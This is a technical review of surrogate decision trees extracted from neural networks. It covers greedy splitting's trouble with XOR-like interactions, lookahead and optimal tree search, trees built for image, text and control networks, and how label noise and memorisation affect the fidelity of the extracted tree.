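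If a split misses both x1 and x2, the procedure faces the same choice again in each branch. A tree of depth five can reliably classify an input only if one of the input's first four tests is on x1 or x2, so that a later test can use the other. On average, this happens for about 8% of inputs. The tree does no better than guessing on the rest, so it agrees with the network on about 54% of inputs. Running the network on more inputs would not help, because every true correlation is zero.

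Growing a larger tree helps, but very slowly. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) prove a limit that holds for trees of any size. They start by deleting the x1 column from the data. Since x1 is equally likely to be on or off regardless of the other features, the output is now independent of every remaining column, and a method that scores features one at a time picks among them at random. With the x1 column restored, the method makes the same choices until it picks x1.

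A path runs out of data after roughly log2(n) tests, where n is the number of samples, because each test about halves what is left. Tan and colleagues show that with d features, the chance that a given input's path tests x1 or x2 is at most

2(log2(n) + 2)/(d − 1).

With 101 features and 2^23 (about 8.4 million) samples, the limit is 2 × 25/100 = 0.5. When a path tests neither feature, the tree's output there cannot depend on them, so it explains none of the variation that XOR produces. On average, then, at least half the variance remains unexplained with up to 8.4 million samples. With 201 features, the same is true up to about 281 trillion samples. The tree may explain even less than this limit allows, because the limit counts a path as a success even if it tests only one of the two features.

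The difficulty is in the search, since a program that tried every pair would almost certainly find the right one from only 30 inputs. There are 5,050 pairs among 101 features. The XOR of a wrong pair matches 30 random labels with probability 2^−30, so the chance that any of the 5,049 wrong pairs matches all 30 is less than 1 in 200,000.

### Which interactions greedy splitting can find

XOR is an extreme case because neither feature has a main effect. Tan and colleagues work out how much of a main effect greedy splitting needs, using the merged-staircase property, a condition Abbe and colleagues introduced to study neural networks.

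If each feature takes the value +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, any function of the features is a sum of products of features, each with its own coefficient. XOR becomes the single product x1·x2, which is +1 when the features are equal and −1 when they differ. A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature.

The function x1 + x2 + x1·x2·x3 has the property because each term adds only one new feature. At the root, only x1 and x2 correlate with the output, so the tree splits on them first. Once both are fixed, the function is a constant plus or minus x3, and x3 becomes the best split. XOR lacks the property because its only term, x1·x2, adds two features at once. Including a main effect for just one of them, as in x1 + x1·x2, gives the function the property.

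Suppose a function depends on s of the d features, and s stays fixed as d grows. If the function lacks the property, the number of samples that greedy splitting needs grows exponentially with d. If it has the property, the error shrinks in proportion to 2^s/n once the number of samples, n, exceeds some multiple of 2^s·log(d). Adding irrelevant features to go from 100 features to 10,000 only doubles this threshold. In both cases, a method that could find the best-fitting tree of depth s would need a number of samples that grows only with log(d).

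The function x1 + x2 + x1·x2 + x2·x3 has the property but is an exception to this result. When x1 is −1, the second and third terms cancel and leave −1 + x2·x3, so that branch of the tree has to fit an XOR of x2 and x3. Exact cancellations have probability zero if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, so Tan and colleagues treat them as exceptions.

An interaction can have this property and still be hard to find. One example is an output that is 1 only when all of s features are on. Each feature has a main effect, but its squared correlation with the output is only 1/(2^s − 1), or about 0.001 for ten features. Tan and colleagues show that greedy splitting needs roughly 2^(2s) samples in this case, while the best-fitting tree needs roughly 2^s. For ten features, that is about a million samples compared with a thousand. Their argument that greedy splitting needs this many samples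 assumes noisy outputs, so it does not directly apply to a network, which always gives the same output for the same input.

A function can also contain one term that greedy splitting finds and another that it misses. In 3·x3 + x1·x2, the first term contributes 9 units of variance and the second 1, so a tree with a single split on x3 has an R² of 0.90. With many irrelevant features, further splits would mostly be arbitrary, and a reader would probably conclude that the network depends on x3 and little else. Neither the diagram nor the score would show that x1 reverses the effect of x2.

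### Why perfect labels do not help

Greedy splitting still struggles with XOR when a tree is extracted from a network, even though the network can supply unlimited labels without the noise found in recorded outcomes. The limit of 8.4 million samples already allows for every label being correct, and the number of samples required grows so quickly with the number of features that extra queries soon become useless.

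A network could well have learned such a function. Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Glasgow that a network with one hidden layer can learn XOR from a number of samples roughly proportional to d. They also cite a result by Kou and colleagues that a network can learn the parity of k features from roughly d^(k−1) samples. With 101 features, a network may therefore learn XOR from a modest dataset, while a greedy tree could miss most of it even after querying that network millions of times.

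However, some ways of training a network have the same limitation as greedy splitting. Abbe and colleagues studied very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in very small steps on one example at a time. When the number of steps is only proportional to d, these networks learn functions with the merged-staircase property, barring exceptional coefficients, and fail to learn those without it. A network trained this way would probably not contain an XOR for the tree to miss. Networks trained with larger batches or for longer, as is common in practice, can learn interactions that the tree misses.

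The theorem for trees applies only to on/off features that are independent and on exactly half the time. Tan and colleagues concede that this is "unlikely to describe any real dataset". Features in real data are usually unbalanced or correlated, and either property can give the individual inputs of an XOR some correlation with the output.

However, an extraction method can itself create the theorem's conditions. TREPAN draws each feature of its artificial inputs separately, so these inputs are close to the theorem's when the features are binary and roughly balanced in the training data. Its m-of-n splits do not avoid this problem, because TREPAN builds them by adding conditions to the best single test. Adding x2 to a test on x1, to form "at least one of x1 and x2", lowers the Gini index from 0.5 to 0.33, but adding x1 to a test on an irrelevant feature does not lower it.

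### Choosing a better query sample

The extractor can also generate inputs with unbalanced features. Suppose each feature is on only 30% of the time. When x1 is on, the XOR is 1 if x2 is off, which happens 70% of the time. When x1 is off, the XOR is 1 only 30% of the time. A split on x1 now lowers the Gini index from 0.487 to 0.42, while a split on an irrelevant feature still doesn't lower it.

Blanc and colleagues prove that for independent on/off features, the gain from a split is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the average outputs of its two branches. Here the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 between x1 and the output. In a sample of 1,000 queries, an irrelevant feature typically has a chance correlation of about 0.03, so greedy splitting would easily find x1, and then x2.

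Skewing the inputs solves the XOR problem with 101 features with almost no drawback. Parity over more features is harder. If each feature is on with probability p, the gap for the parity of k features is |1 − 2p|^(k−1). For five features, the gap is only 0.026 when p is 0.3, but 0.41 when p is 0.1. The drawback of the stronger skew is that all five features are off in 59% of the inputs, so most of the query sample covers only one of their 32 possible combinations.

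Blanc and colleagues describe a more general version of this remedy, which Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach proved for smoothed distributions. In these distributions, a small random amount shifts each feature's probability of being on. If the network's output depends on only k features, greedy splitting on such inputs produces a tree of depth k that is always right. Brutzkus and colleagues conjectured that a similar result holds for any function that a tree of depth k can compute. Such a tree can use many more than k features in total, because different branches can test different ones.

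Blanc and colleagues disproved the conjecture. Their counterexample builds on the addressing function, which has k address bits and 2^k memory bits. With three address bits, there are eight memory bits, and the address selects which one is the output. A tree of depth four can compute this by testing the three address bits and then the selected memory bit.

Greedy splitting tends to test the bits in the wrong order. If all bits are balanced, each memory bit has a small main effect because it is the output for one input in eight, while the address bits have none. Skewing the inputs can give the address bits a main effect too. To prevent this, Blanc and colleagues replace each address bit with the parity of several new bits, which makes the effect of each new bit tiny. Greedy splitting then tests memory bits first, although each matters for only a small share of inputs.

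In the final construction, a tree whose depth is proportional to k computes the function exactly, but greedy splitting needs a depth of at least 2^k to make its error small. This holds even with unlimited data, for every smoothed distribution that keeps the features reasonably balanced and for a broad class of impurity measures. In a related construction, the function depends on only a few features for nearly all inputs, but greedy splitting still has to build very deep trees. The guarantee for functions of k features can therefore fail for a network that differs only slightly from such a function.

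These results limit only what an extractor can achieve by changing how often each feature is on. An extractor that can run the network on any input has other options. If the network computes the XOR of two features, x1 and x2, out of 101, the extractor could take one input and flip each feature in turn. The output changes only when x1 or x2 is flipped, so 102 runs of the network identify both. Greedy splitting on those two features alone then gives the exact tree.

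Flipping features from a range of starting inputs would produce a similar shortlist for any network that uses few features. It would help less with a network that depends slightly on each of hundreds of features, because nearly every flip would change the output a little. TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues instead generate inputs that resemble the training data, so they benefit from skewed features only when the features in that data are already skewed.

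### Features that use up the tree's depth

So far, the features competing with x1 and x2 have been useless. Greedy splitting is even more likely to pass over x1 and x2 when other features are individually informative, because splitting on those features improves the fit immediately.

In *MotherTree*, Wang and Johansson (2026) tested this with artificial data. The label was the parity of two to five on/off features. They also included up to four distractors, each a noisy copy of the label that matched it with a fixed probability between 50% and 70%. No tree could exceed a depth of five. The labels had no noise, and each dataset had 2,000 examples and at most seven features, so there was plenty of data to find the right tree.

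When a label is the parity of two features, a depth-two tree that splits on those features classifies every example correctly. But if there are also four distractor features that each match the label 70% of the time, greedy splitting starts with a distractor, because that split lowers the Gini index from 0.5 to 0.42 and a split on a parity feature does not lower it at all. It chooses distractors at the next three levels for the same reason. A tree limited to five levels then has room to split on only one parity feature, which is useless without the other.

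The resulting tree would still seem to perform well. Wang and Johansson derive the best AUC possible from distractors alone. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Their formula gives a maximum of 0.87 for four such distractors. The tree would be right about 78% of the time, even though nearly all its tests would be on features that play no part in determining the label.

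In the experiments, most methods for training trees got sharply worse once the distractors outnumbered the spare levels. Without distractors, greedy splitting did better on the parity of five features than methods that train a tree by gradient descent. This is a modest result, because a greedy tree with five levels can test all five features on every path, and the order makes no difference.

MotherTree is a neural network, trained on a large number of artificial tables, that reads a table of labelled examples and outputs a complete tree. Wang and Johansson then fine-tune that tree on the examples. The fine-tuned trees lost accuracy more gradually than most others as the number of distractors increased, which suggests that choosing all the splits together makes a tree less dependent on features that are informative on their own. But they don't think the method fully solves parity.

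Whether such distractors affect a surrogate tree depends on the query sample. In real data, a feature that the network ignores can still correlate with its output, for example through a feature that the network uses. This correlation disappears if the extractor draws each feature independently. But a network can also use some features in a simple way and others only in combination. The simple ones then take up the top levels of the tree however the extractor draws its inputs, and a small tree may have no splits left for the combination.

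Greedy splitting can choose a pure noise feature over the features that determine the class. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers an XOR sample in which the two classes are exactly balanced, both overall and on each side of a split on x1 or x2. If any noise feature divides the classes even slightly unevenly, greedy splitting is certain to choose noise at the root. The paper proves this for a rule that minimises misclassifications. It also holds for the Gini index, because splitting on x1 or x2 gains exactly zero and splitting on the noise feature gains slightly more. The exact balance is artificial, though. In an ordinary random sample, x1 and x2 also have small chance correlations with the class, so each is about as likely to be chosen as any one noise feature.

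### Looking more than one split ahead

One remedy is to judge a split by the tree that can follow it. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents two algorithms that do this. SPLIT tries all combinations of splits down to a chosen depth and compares them by completing each one greedily. It then replaces the greedy parts of the best tree with the best possible subtrees. LicketySPLIT is faster and looks only one split ahead. It tries every possible root split, grows a greedy tree on each side, and keeps the root whose finished tree has the lowest error, including a penalty for extra leaves. It then repeats the process in both branches.

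On XOR, LicketySPLIT would try x1 at the root, and greedy splitting would then complete the tree perfectly. No irrelevant feature does as well, so LicketySPLIT would choose x1 or x2. With the parity of three features, looking one split ahead is no longer enough, because fixing x1 leaves an XOR of the other two, which greedy splitting can complete only by luck.

Babbar and colleagues prove that, for any depth limit, there is a data distribution on which SPLIT is almost always right while a greedy tree of the same depth does hardly better than a coin flip. They prove a similar result for LicketySPLIT. Zou and colleagues prove that their lookahead method always finds an error-free tree for XOR with noise features if it can use at least two levels. These theorems show that bad cases for greedy splitting exist and that lookahead can solve them, but not how often such cases arise.

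Looking ahead sometimes produced a substantially worse tree than greedy splitting in an earlier study by Murthy and Salzberg, which Babbar and colleagues cite. The method in that study optimised an impurity measure a few steps ahead. SPLIT instead minimises the errors of the finished tree plus a penalty for leaves, and Babbar and colleagues prove that a greedy tree under the same limits cannot beat it on the training data.

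Searching for the best possible tree avoids this problem, but soon requires a great deal of computation. In *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference*, Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues (2025) count the number of possible trees when all features are binary.

| Maximum depth | Trees with 10 features | Trees with 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 5.3 million | 941 million |
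| 4 | 56 trillion | 8.4 × 10^18 |

Optimal algorithms avoid checking each tree separately by reusing results for subtrees and ruling out whole groups of trees at once, but their running time still rises steeply with the number of features. By the formulas that Babbar and colleagues give, ten times as many features would make greedy splitting ten times slower, LicketySPLIT about 100 times slower, and an optimal search at depth five 100,000 times slower in the worst case.

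Adding depth slows an exact search just as much. On a dataset of 748 blood donors with four features, the exact method of Zou and colleagues took 0.45 seconds at depth three and 34.7 seconds at depth four. Greedy splitting took about 0.0001 seconds at both depths. Continuous features slow the exact search further because every distinct value in the query sample can supply another threshold. Running the network on more inputs may therefore also make the best tree harder to find.

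Approximate methods recover much of the difference between greedy and optimal trees. On a dataset of bike rentals, Babbar and colleagues report times of about 1,000 seconds for an optimal method, ten seconds for SPLIT and one second for LicketySPLIT, with similar test errors. They also found that greedy splits are usually close to the best available near the leaves but do more damage near the root. This is a problem for surrogate trees, because readers tend to treat the features at the top as the most important. The finding also suggests that an extractor with limited computing time should spend most of it on the first few splits.

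### How often this matters in real data

None of these studies counts how many XOR-like interactions occur in real data or in trained networks. The closest evidence comes from comparing greedy trees with optimal trees of the same depth, both trained on true labels. If interactions without main effects were common and important, greedy trees should do much worse than optimal ones.

Greedy trees do only slightly worse than optimal trees on average. Babbar and colleagues cite two studies with an average gap of one to two percentage points, although the gap reached ten on some datasets. On 42 small datasets, Zou and colleagues found an average test accuracy of 81.4% for greedy trees of depth three and 82.6% for optimal trees of the same depth.

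Greedy trees do much worse on some datasets than on average. Zou and colleagues computed how far greedy trees fell short of the best possible tree on ten datasets. At depth four, the average shortfall by their relative measure was 5.0%, but on one dataset, Monks-problems-1, it was 16.3%. In this artificial dataset, the label is positive when two features have the same value or a third has one particular value. A test for equality between two features is close to an XOR, so one would expect greedy splitting to do poorly here. Zou and colleagues' approximate lookahead method reduced the shortfall on this dataset to 2.5%.

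Greedy trees can score higher than optimal ones. On 30 two-class tasks from the TabArena collection, with up to 1,000 training examples each, Wang and Johansson report an average AUC of 0.731 for greedy trees and 0.692 for DL8.5, an optimal method. But they ran DL8.5 on features grouped into five bins, which left it far fewer thresholds to choose from, so its trees were optimal only for that coarser data. The best tree on the training examples is also not always the best on new ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that greedy splitting finds the right structure.

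The comparisons of greedy and optimal trees suggest that interactions with no main effects seldom make a large difference to the accuracy of small trees on standard datasets. They provide weaker evidence about networks. If an interaction needs more levels than the trees have, neither tree can represent it, so it does not widen the accuracy gap between them. A network may also combine features in ways that the recorded outcomes do not require, particularly for inputs unlike its training data, and comparing trees trained on those outcomes cannot detect this.

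## Trees for image, text and control networks

A surrogate tree for a loan-screening network can split on income because income is a table column with a clear meaning. Many deep networks instead take in pixels, pieces of text or sensor readings. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, since the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the grass behind it after the camera moves slightly. Similarly, the word "bad" counts against a film in "a bad film" but in its favour in "not bad at all". These networks rely on combinations of many inputs, which a small tree that tests one feature at each split represents poorly.

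Whoever extracts the tree therefore has to choose what its tests use. With tests on raw inputs, such as single pixels, the tree covers the whole route from input to output but doesn't explain what the tested inputs mean together. With tests on parts that people define, such as regions of a photograph, a reader can understand each test, but the tree omits how the network recognises what is in a part. Tests can also use quantities read from inside the network, which already combine many inputs. The tree then describes only the last stage of the computation, from those quantities to the output.

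### Splitting on pixels

*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) applies ordinary decision trees to MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Trees trained on an image network's output scores were more accurate at every depth tested than trees trained on the true labels. The network classified 99.25% of test images correctly. The experiments stop at depth ten, on the grounds that people would find deeper trees extremely hard to follow.

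A tree ten levels deep is already large, with up to 1,023 tests, each on one of 784 pixels. A path might show that one pixel is dark and another is light, but not that both belong to the loop of a 9. Single-pixel tests are also a poor match for what image networks compute. For example, an edge is a difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so a tree needs a series of splits to approximate the test for even one edge.

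Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, avoided the staircase by letting each node test all the pixels at once. Node i has a filter w_i, with one weight for each pixel, and a bias b_i. An image x takes one of the two branches with probability

p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i·x + b_i)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the decision is. The tree is "soft" because an image goes down both branches with some probability. Each leaf holds a probability for each of the ten digits.

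Frosst and Hinton's eight-level soft tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels, while their neural network reached 99.21%. Training the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions raised its accuracy to 96.76%, about halfway between those two results.

These accuracy figures also put bounds on fidelity. The tree and the network must disagree on at least 2.45% of the test images, the difference between their accuracies. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 4.03% of images. Fidelity was therefore between about 96.0% and 97.5%.

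*A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) presents interpretability as the soft tree's advantage over the more accurate network, but this advantage is limited. A full tree of depth eight has 255 internal nodes, each with 784 weights and a bias, so these nodes have 200,175 parameters. A reader can display each node's weights as a small picture and look for a pattern of strokes, but must then interpret 255 unlabelled pictures. For a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, each node would have 196,608 weights.

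### Splitting on parts of a photograph

*LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) explains one photograph at a time, like LIME, but fits a tree instead of a linear formula. It replaces pixels with segments that a person can point to, which it finds with an algorithm that follows edges. It then makes a copy of the photograph for every combination of visible and blacked-out segments, which gives 256 copies for eight segments, and runs the network on all of them. Each test in the tree checks whether a segment is visible, and each leaf gives probabilities for several classes at once.

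The test used 1,659 ImageNet photographs and Inception v3, a deep image network. The error measure was the squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's, with more weight given to copies closer to the original photograph. For the network's top class, the average was 0.0367 for LIME and 0.0060 for trees with two thirds of the maximum depth, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.19 and 0.08 in the probability. With eight segments, two thirds of the maximum depth is about five levels, or up to 32 leaves.

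A complete tree had no error because it has a leaf for every combination of segments, so it is a table of the network's outputs. Eight segments require 256 leaves and eleven require 2,048.

A small tree can be much less faithful to the network than a complete one. For a photograph of a dog and a tennis ball, the network gives "tennis ball" a probability of 99.28%. A tree of depth two splits first on the segment with the ball. If the ball is hidden and the dog's face is visible, this tree rates golden retriever and Labrador as nearly equally likely. But when only the ball is hidden, the network gives golden retriever 97%. The tree differs so much because its leaf averages over 64 copies of the photograph, most of which also hide other parts of the dog.

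The complete tree also shows effects of combining segments that a reader would be unlikely to guess. If the ball stays visible but three other segments are hidden, including the dog's face, the network's top prediction becomes golden retriever, at 54%. Hiding the ball together with one segment of the dog changes the prediction back to "tennis ball". The tree represents these predictions correctly but doesn't explain them. Neighbouring segments probably contain some of the ball's pixels, but testing whole segments cannot show which pixels mattered or how the network used them.

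The results also depend on how segments are hidden. In *LIMEtree*, an earlier version of the work, Sokol and Flach (2020) hid all but one of the eleven segments of a photograph that Inception v3 had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they filled each hidden segment with its average colour, the network still predicted Eskimo dog, at 77%. When they filled the segments with black, it predicted Siberian husky, at 59%. Average colours can leave outlines visible, while large black patches rarely occur in ordinary photographs. A tree can match the network perfectly with either fill and give a different explanation each time.

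People may struggle to read these trees even when they are tiny. A pilot study tested eight participants, six of whom had a background in machine learning, using images with three segments, so each tree had at most eight leaves. Participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME, but they all rated working out explanations as difficult or very difficult with the tree and easy or very easy with LIME. The gain in correct answers is only suggestive because the study was so small.

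Sokol and Flach respond that nobody needs to read a large tree, because a program can search it for the smallest change that would alter a prediction, or for the most important segments, and show the answer as a picture. This is a reasonable use of a complete tree, but it gives up the original aim of reading the tree in place of the network. When the tree is complete, the program could also get the same answers from a list of the network's outputs.

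### Splitting on quantities inside the network

Trees can also take their features from a network's own hidden units. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) extracts a separate tree from each layer of networks with ten hidden layers, trained on MNIST and on FMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Trees from the deeper layers came very close to the network's test accuracy and used fewer splits than the layer had units.

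A tree fitted to a late layer can be small because the earlier layers have already done most of the combining of features. The tree shows how the network gets from that layer to a class, but a test such as "unit 14 is active" means nothing to a reader who does not know what activates unit 14. To find that out, the reader would need an explanation of most of the network.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for internal quantities that come with names in language models trained further to classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary messages. Their main classifiers have 0.8 billion parameters. J-Miner reads the internal state at each word or word fragment, in ten layers from the second half of the network. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a state in one layer would affect the final layer and converts that effect into a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary.

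J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring entries at each position. A variable such as "amazing" is on if that entry is in the top three at any position in the text. After removing terms that name the classes, J-Miner ranks the variables by how much more often they are on for one predicted class than for the other. It keeps the top 16 and fits a rule to the classifier's predictions.

Gao and colleagues fitted Boolean rules and scorecards rather than decision trees. A Boolean rule joins at most five conditions with "and" and "or", so a tree with at most 32 leaves could express it. A scorecard gives each of the 16 variables a positive or negative weight and predicts a class from the total. For comparison, they fitted scorecards to 16 words that appear in the text. The table gives fidelity on new texts.

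| Task | Boolean rule, internal variables | Scorecard, internal variables | Scorecard, literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Formality | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Toxicity | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |

The scorecards exceeded 90% fidelity on three tasks with 16 variables. They reached 90.2% on IMDB with 32 variables, but only 82.8% on sarcasm even with 64. The Boolean rules, which are closer to what a small tree can express, did worse on every task, by 6.2 points on IMDB and slightly on the others. A likely reason for the IMDB gap is that film reviews contain many small pieces of evidence that add up, and trees are bad at representing sums. But the Boolean rules also used at most five variables, so the comparison does not isolate that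 cause.

Both kinds of rule are easy to follow, but the names of the variables are harder to interpret. On average, a variable's name appeared in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable was on. For example, the variable "amazing" is on for the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" because of the word "soooo", even though the message contains no praise. It counts towards a positive verdict, but the variables "bad" and "worse" outweigh it.

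High fidelity also does not show that the variables' names are apt. Gao and colleagues repeated the procedure on four tasks with a simpler way of reading the internal states. Fidelity was 90.8%, compared with 89.9% for the Jacobian lens, but only 24 of the 64 selected variables had complete English words as names, down from 63 of 64 with the Jacobian lens. Most of the other names were fragments from other scripts, such as Arabic or Chinese.

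They also tested whether the variables identify words that affect the classifier's output. For each text, they took the active variable with the most influence on the scorecard and deleted the words where it appeared. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" appeared at the words "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words reversed the classification. Across the six tasks, these deletions moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction between 51% and 74% of the time. Deleting the same number of random words did so 12.45 percentage points less often on average. The variables give some information about what affects the classifier's output, but the prediction for a single text is often wrong.

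Gao and colleagues also trained a small separate model to predict the 16 variables from the text, and fed its predictions into the unchanged scorecards. The model predicted all 16 correctly for only 18.4% of texts, but average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. Its mistakes tended to push the score towards the classifier's decision. A rule can therefore agree with a classifier more often while giving an inaccurate account of the internal evidence it was meant to show.

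### Trees for control networks

Control networks choose actions from measurements such as positions, speeds and electrical loads. These inputs usually have names, so a reader can understand a single test in a tree. But good control often depends on several measurements at once, which makes the trees large.

Three studies from 2026 cover different control tasks. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) extracted a tree from a neural network that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated power grid by changing how equipment is connected. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for targets. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) covered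 ten control tasks, including two simulated moving bodies, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They compared the tree with the network by task score rather than by the actions chosen.

| Task | Tree size | Agreement with the network's action | Task score, tree / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 100 leaves, depth 18 | 78.3% | 5,584 / 4,530 |
| Five drones | about 1,800 internal nodes per drone, depth 15 | 97.9% | – |
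| Five drones | about 4,200 internal nodes per drone, depth 20 | 98.3% | – |
| HalfCheetah | at most 1,024 leaves | – | 5,023 / 8,898 |
| Walker2d | at most 1,024 leaves | – | 1,815 / 3,917 |

The power-grid tree is the easiest of these to read, at least in part. A single leaf within its top three levels covers 89.6% of the samples and outputs one particular reconnection, and an engineer could check the few tests that lead to it. The other 10.4% of the samples are spread over 99 leaves, some of them 18 tests deep. These samples are the unusual situations in which a different action might be needed.

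The tree's action was among the network's three most probable actions in 99.9% of states. There were 219 possible actions, but the network mostly chose two of them, so a tree that usually output one of those two could score well on this measure without reproducing how the network chose between them.

Dmitruka and Freivalds also shuffled inputs to compare which ones the two models depend on. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree mainly on how the equipment was connected. This method can give misleading results when inputs are correlated, as they are likely to be in a power grid. Still, an operator who read the tree to learn what the network responds to would probably get the wrong answer.

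The tree was nevertheless the better controller. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulated episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes picked poor actions at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The tree is therefore a good candidate to replace the network, but it does not describe the network closely, because it performs much better.

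The drone trees agree with their networks far more often, partly because Farooq and Iqbal designed better features. With only the 14 raw observations, a tree of depth 15 reached 78.2% agreement. Adding spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 89.4%. Features of the messages between drones raised it to 94.7%, and features of the task to 97.9%. Some of the improvement comes from new information and not just a more convenient form of the same information, because the networks also receive messages from neighbouring drones, which the raw observations do not include.

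Nobody could take in 1,800 tests for each drone. Limiting the tree to ten levels lowered agreement to 91.2% and could still leave about a thousand tests. Some tests also check which of 128 message codes a neighbour sent, and no person assigned meanings to those codes.

Farooq and Iqbal translate the tree into a form that a program can check for properties such as a low risk of collision. They do not expect anyone to read the whole tree, and suggest that human auditors instead extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to dangerous situations. Such a subtree can be readable, but it covers only the part of the tree that the auditor thought to ask about. The full tree also disagrees with the network most where the drones interact most, with 68% of disagreements occurring when a drone had at least three neighbours within communication range.

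On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, trees with 1,024 leaves scored only 56% and 46% of what the networks did, even though trees that size are already too large to read. Ringer and Tokic attribute the shortfall to the limit on leaves. HalfCheetah has six joints, and each leaf gives one fixed combination of forces. If the leaves were shared out evenly, 1,024 combinations would allow only about three levels of force per joint.

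Ringer and Tokic mainly propose pruning such trees, removing branches as long as the score stays high enough. On a task of landing a spacecraft, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average score from 236.5 to 206.4, with large variation between attempts. A person could probably study 32 leaves, although Ringer and Tokic did not test this with users and acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a rough guide to readability. Their pruning method checks whether the spacecraft still lands well, not whether the tree still chooses the network's actions. The final tree may therefore succeed in a different way from the network, which is a problem if it is meant to explain the network.

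A well-chosen feature can keep a tree small without pruning. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) used a decision tree to copy a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They added one feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its rotation speed. One test on this sum can replace many separate tests on angle and speed. The sum estimates where the pole is heading, so it has a clear physical meaning, unlike the filters in a soft tree. A tree of depth seven matched the network's success, balancing the pole in all 50 test episodes, but it switched rapidly between pushes in opposite directions, while the network's force changed smoothly.

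People can also choose readable inputs before training starts. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) uses a language model to supervise a warehouse robot that sometimes gets stuck. The model reads a report with about forty named fields, such as how long the robot has stood still, and chooses an action such as waiting, planning a new route or calling a person. A tree takes over decisions the model has made more than once. After 200 practice layouts, the tree had about 30 rules, with thresholds taken from tests people had written.

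On 20 new layouts, the trees handled 18.3 correctly on average, compared with 16.3 for the language model alone. A person could read 30 such rules and object to one of them. But the trees are not pure copies of the model, because the system replays each episode without the model's intervention and drops rules that don't help. The trees show how the robot will now behave, but not how the language model got from a report to a decision.

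## How noise and outliers reach the tree

Noise can make a surrogate tree misleading even if the tree has well-chosen tests and enough leaves. "Noise" can refer to four different problems, which reach the tree in different ways.

| Kind of noise | Example from loan screening | How it reaches the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the network's training data | The records list a borrower who repaid as a defaulter | The network learns the wrong label and repeats it |
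| Errors in feature values | A clerk enters an income of 62,000 instead of 26,000 | The network learns a blurred relationship and the tree copies it |
| Irrelevant features | The applicant's account number | The feature matches the network's outputs by chance in the query sample |
| Irregularities in the function the network learned | The network refuses a small pocket of applicants but approves similar ones all around it | Some queries fall in the pocket |

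Surrogate trees have some protection from label noise that ordinary trees lack, because they learn from a network's outputs instead of the original labels. In ordinary data, two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no random errors. A wrong label in the network's training data therefore affects the tree only through what the network learned from it.

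### Wrong labels that the network memorises

Networks can learn many wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced some labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with random wrong digits. They then trained networks with two hidden layers for 200 passes through the training data.

| Share of wrong labels | Mislabelled images given their true digit, epoch 5 | Mislabelled images given their wrong label, epoch 200 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
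|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 43.0% |

After five epochs, the network had corrected most of the wrong labels, so a tree extracted then would have learned from fairly clean data. After 200 epochs, the network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, a tree trained on this network's outputs for the training images would receive about as many wrong labels as the original data contained. Training the tree on new images would not avoid the problem, because the final network also misclassified 14.5% of the test images, compared with 1.5% for a network trained on correct labels.

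A tree that smooths away these mistakes is less faithful to the network than one that copies them, but it may be more accurate. For example, a tree that always gave the true digit would agree with the final network on only 85.5% of test images. An auditor looking for the network's mistakes would learn little from such a tree, although it would be a much better classifier.

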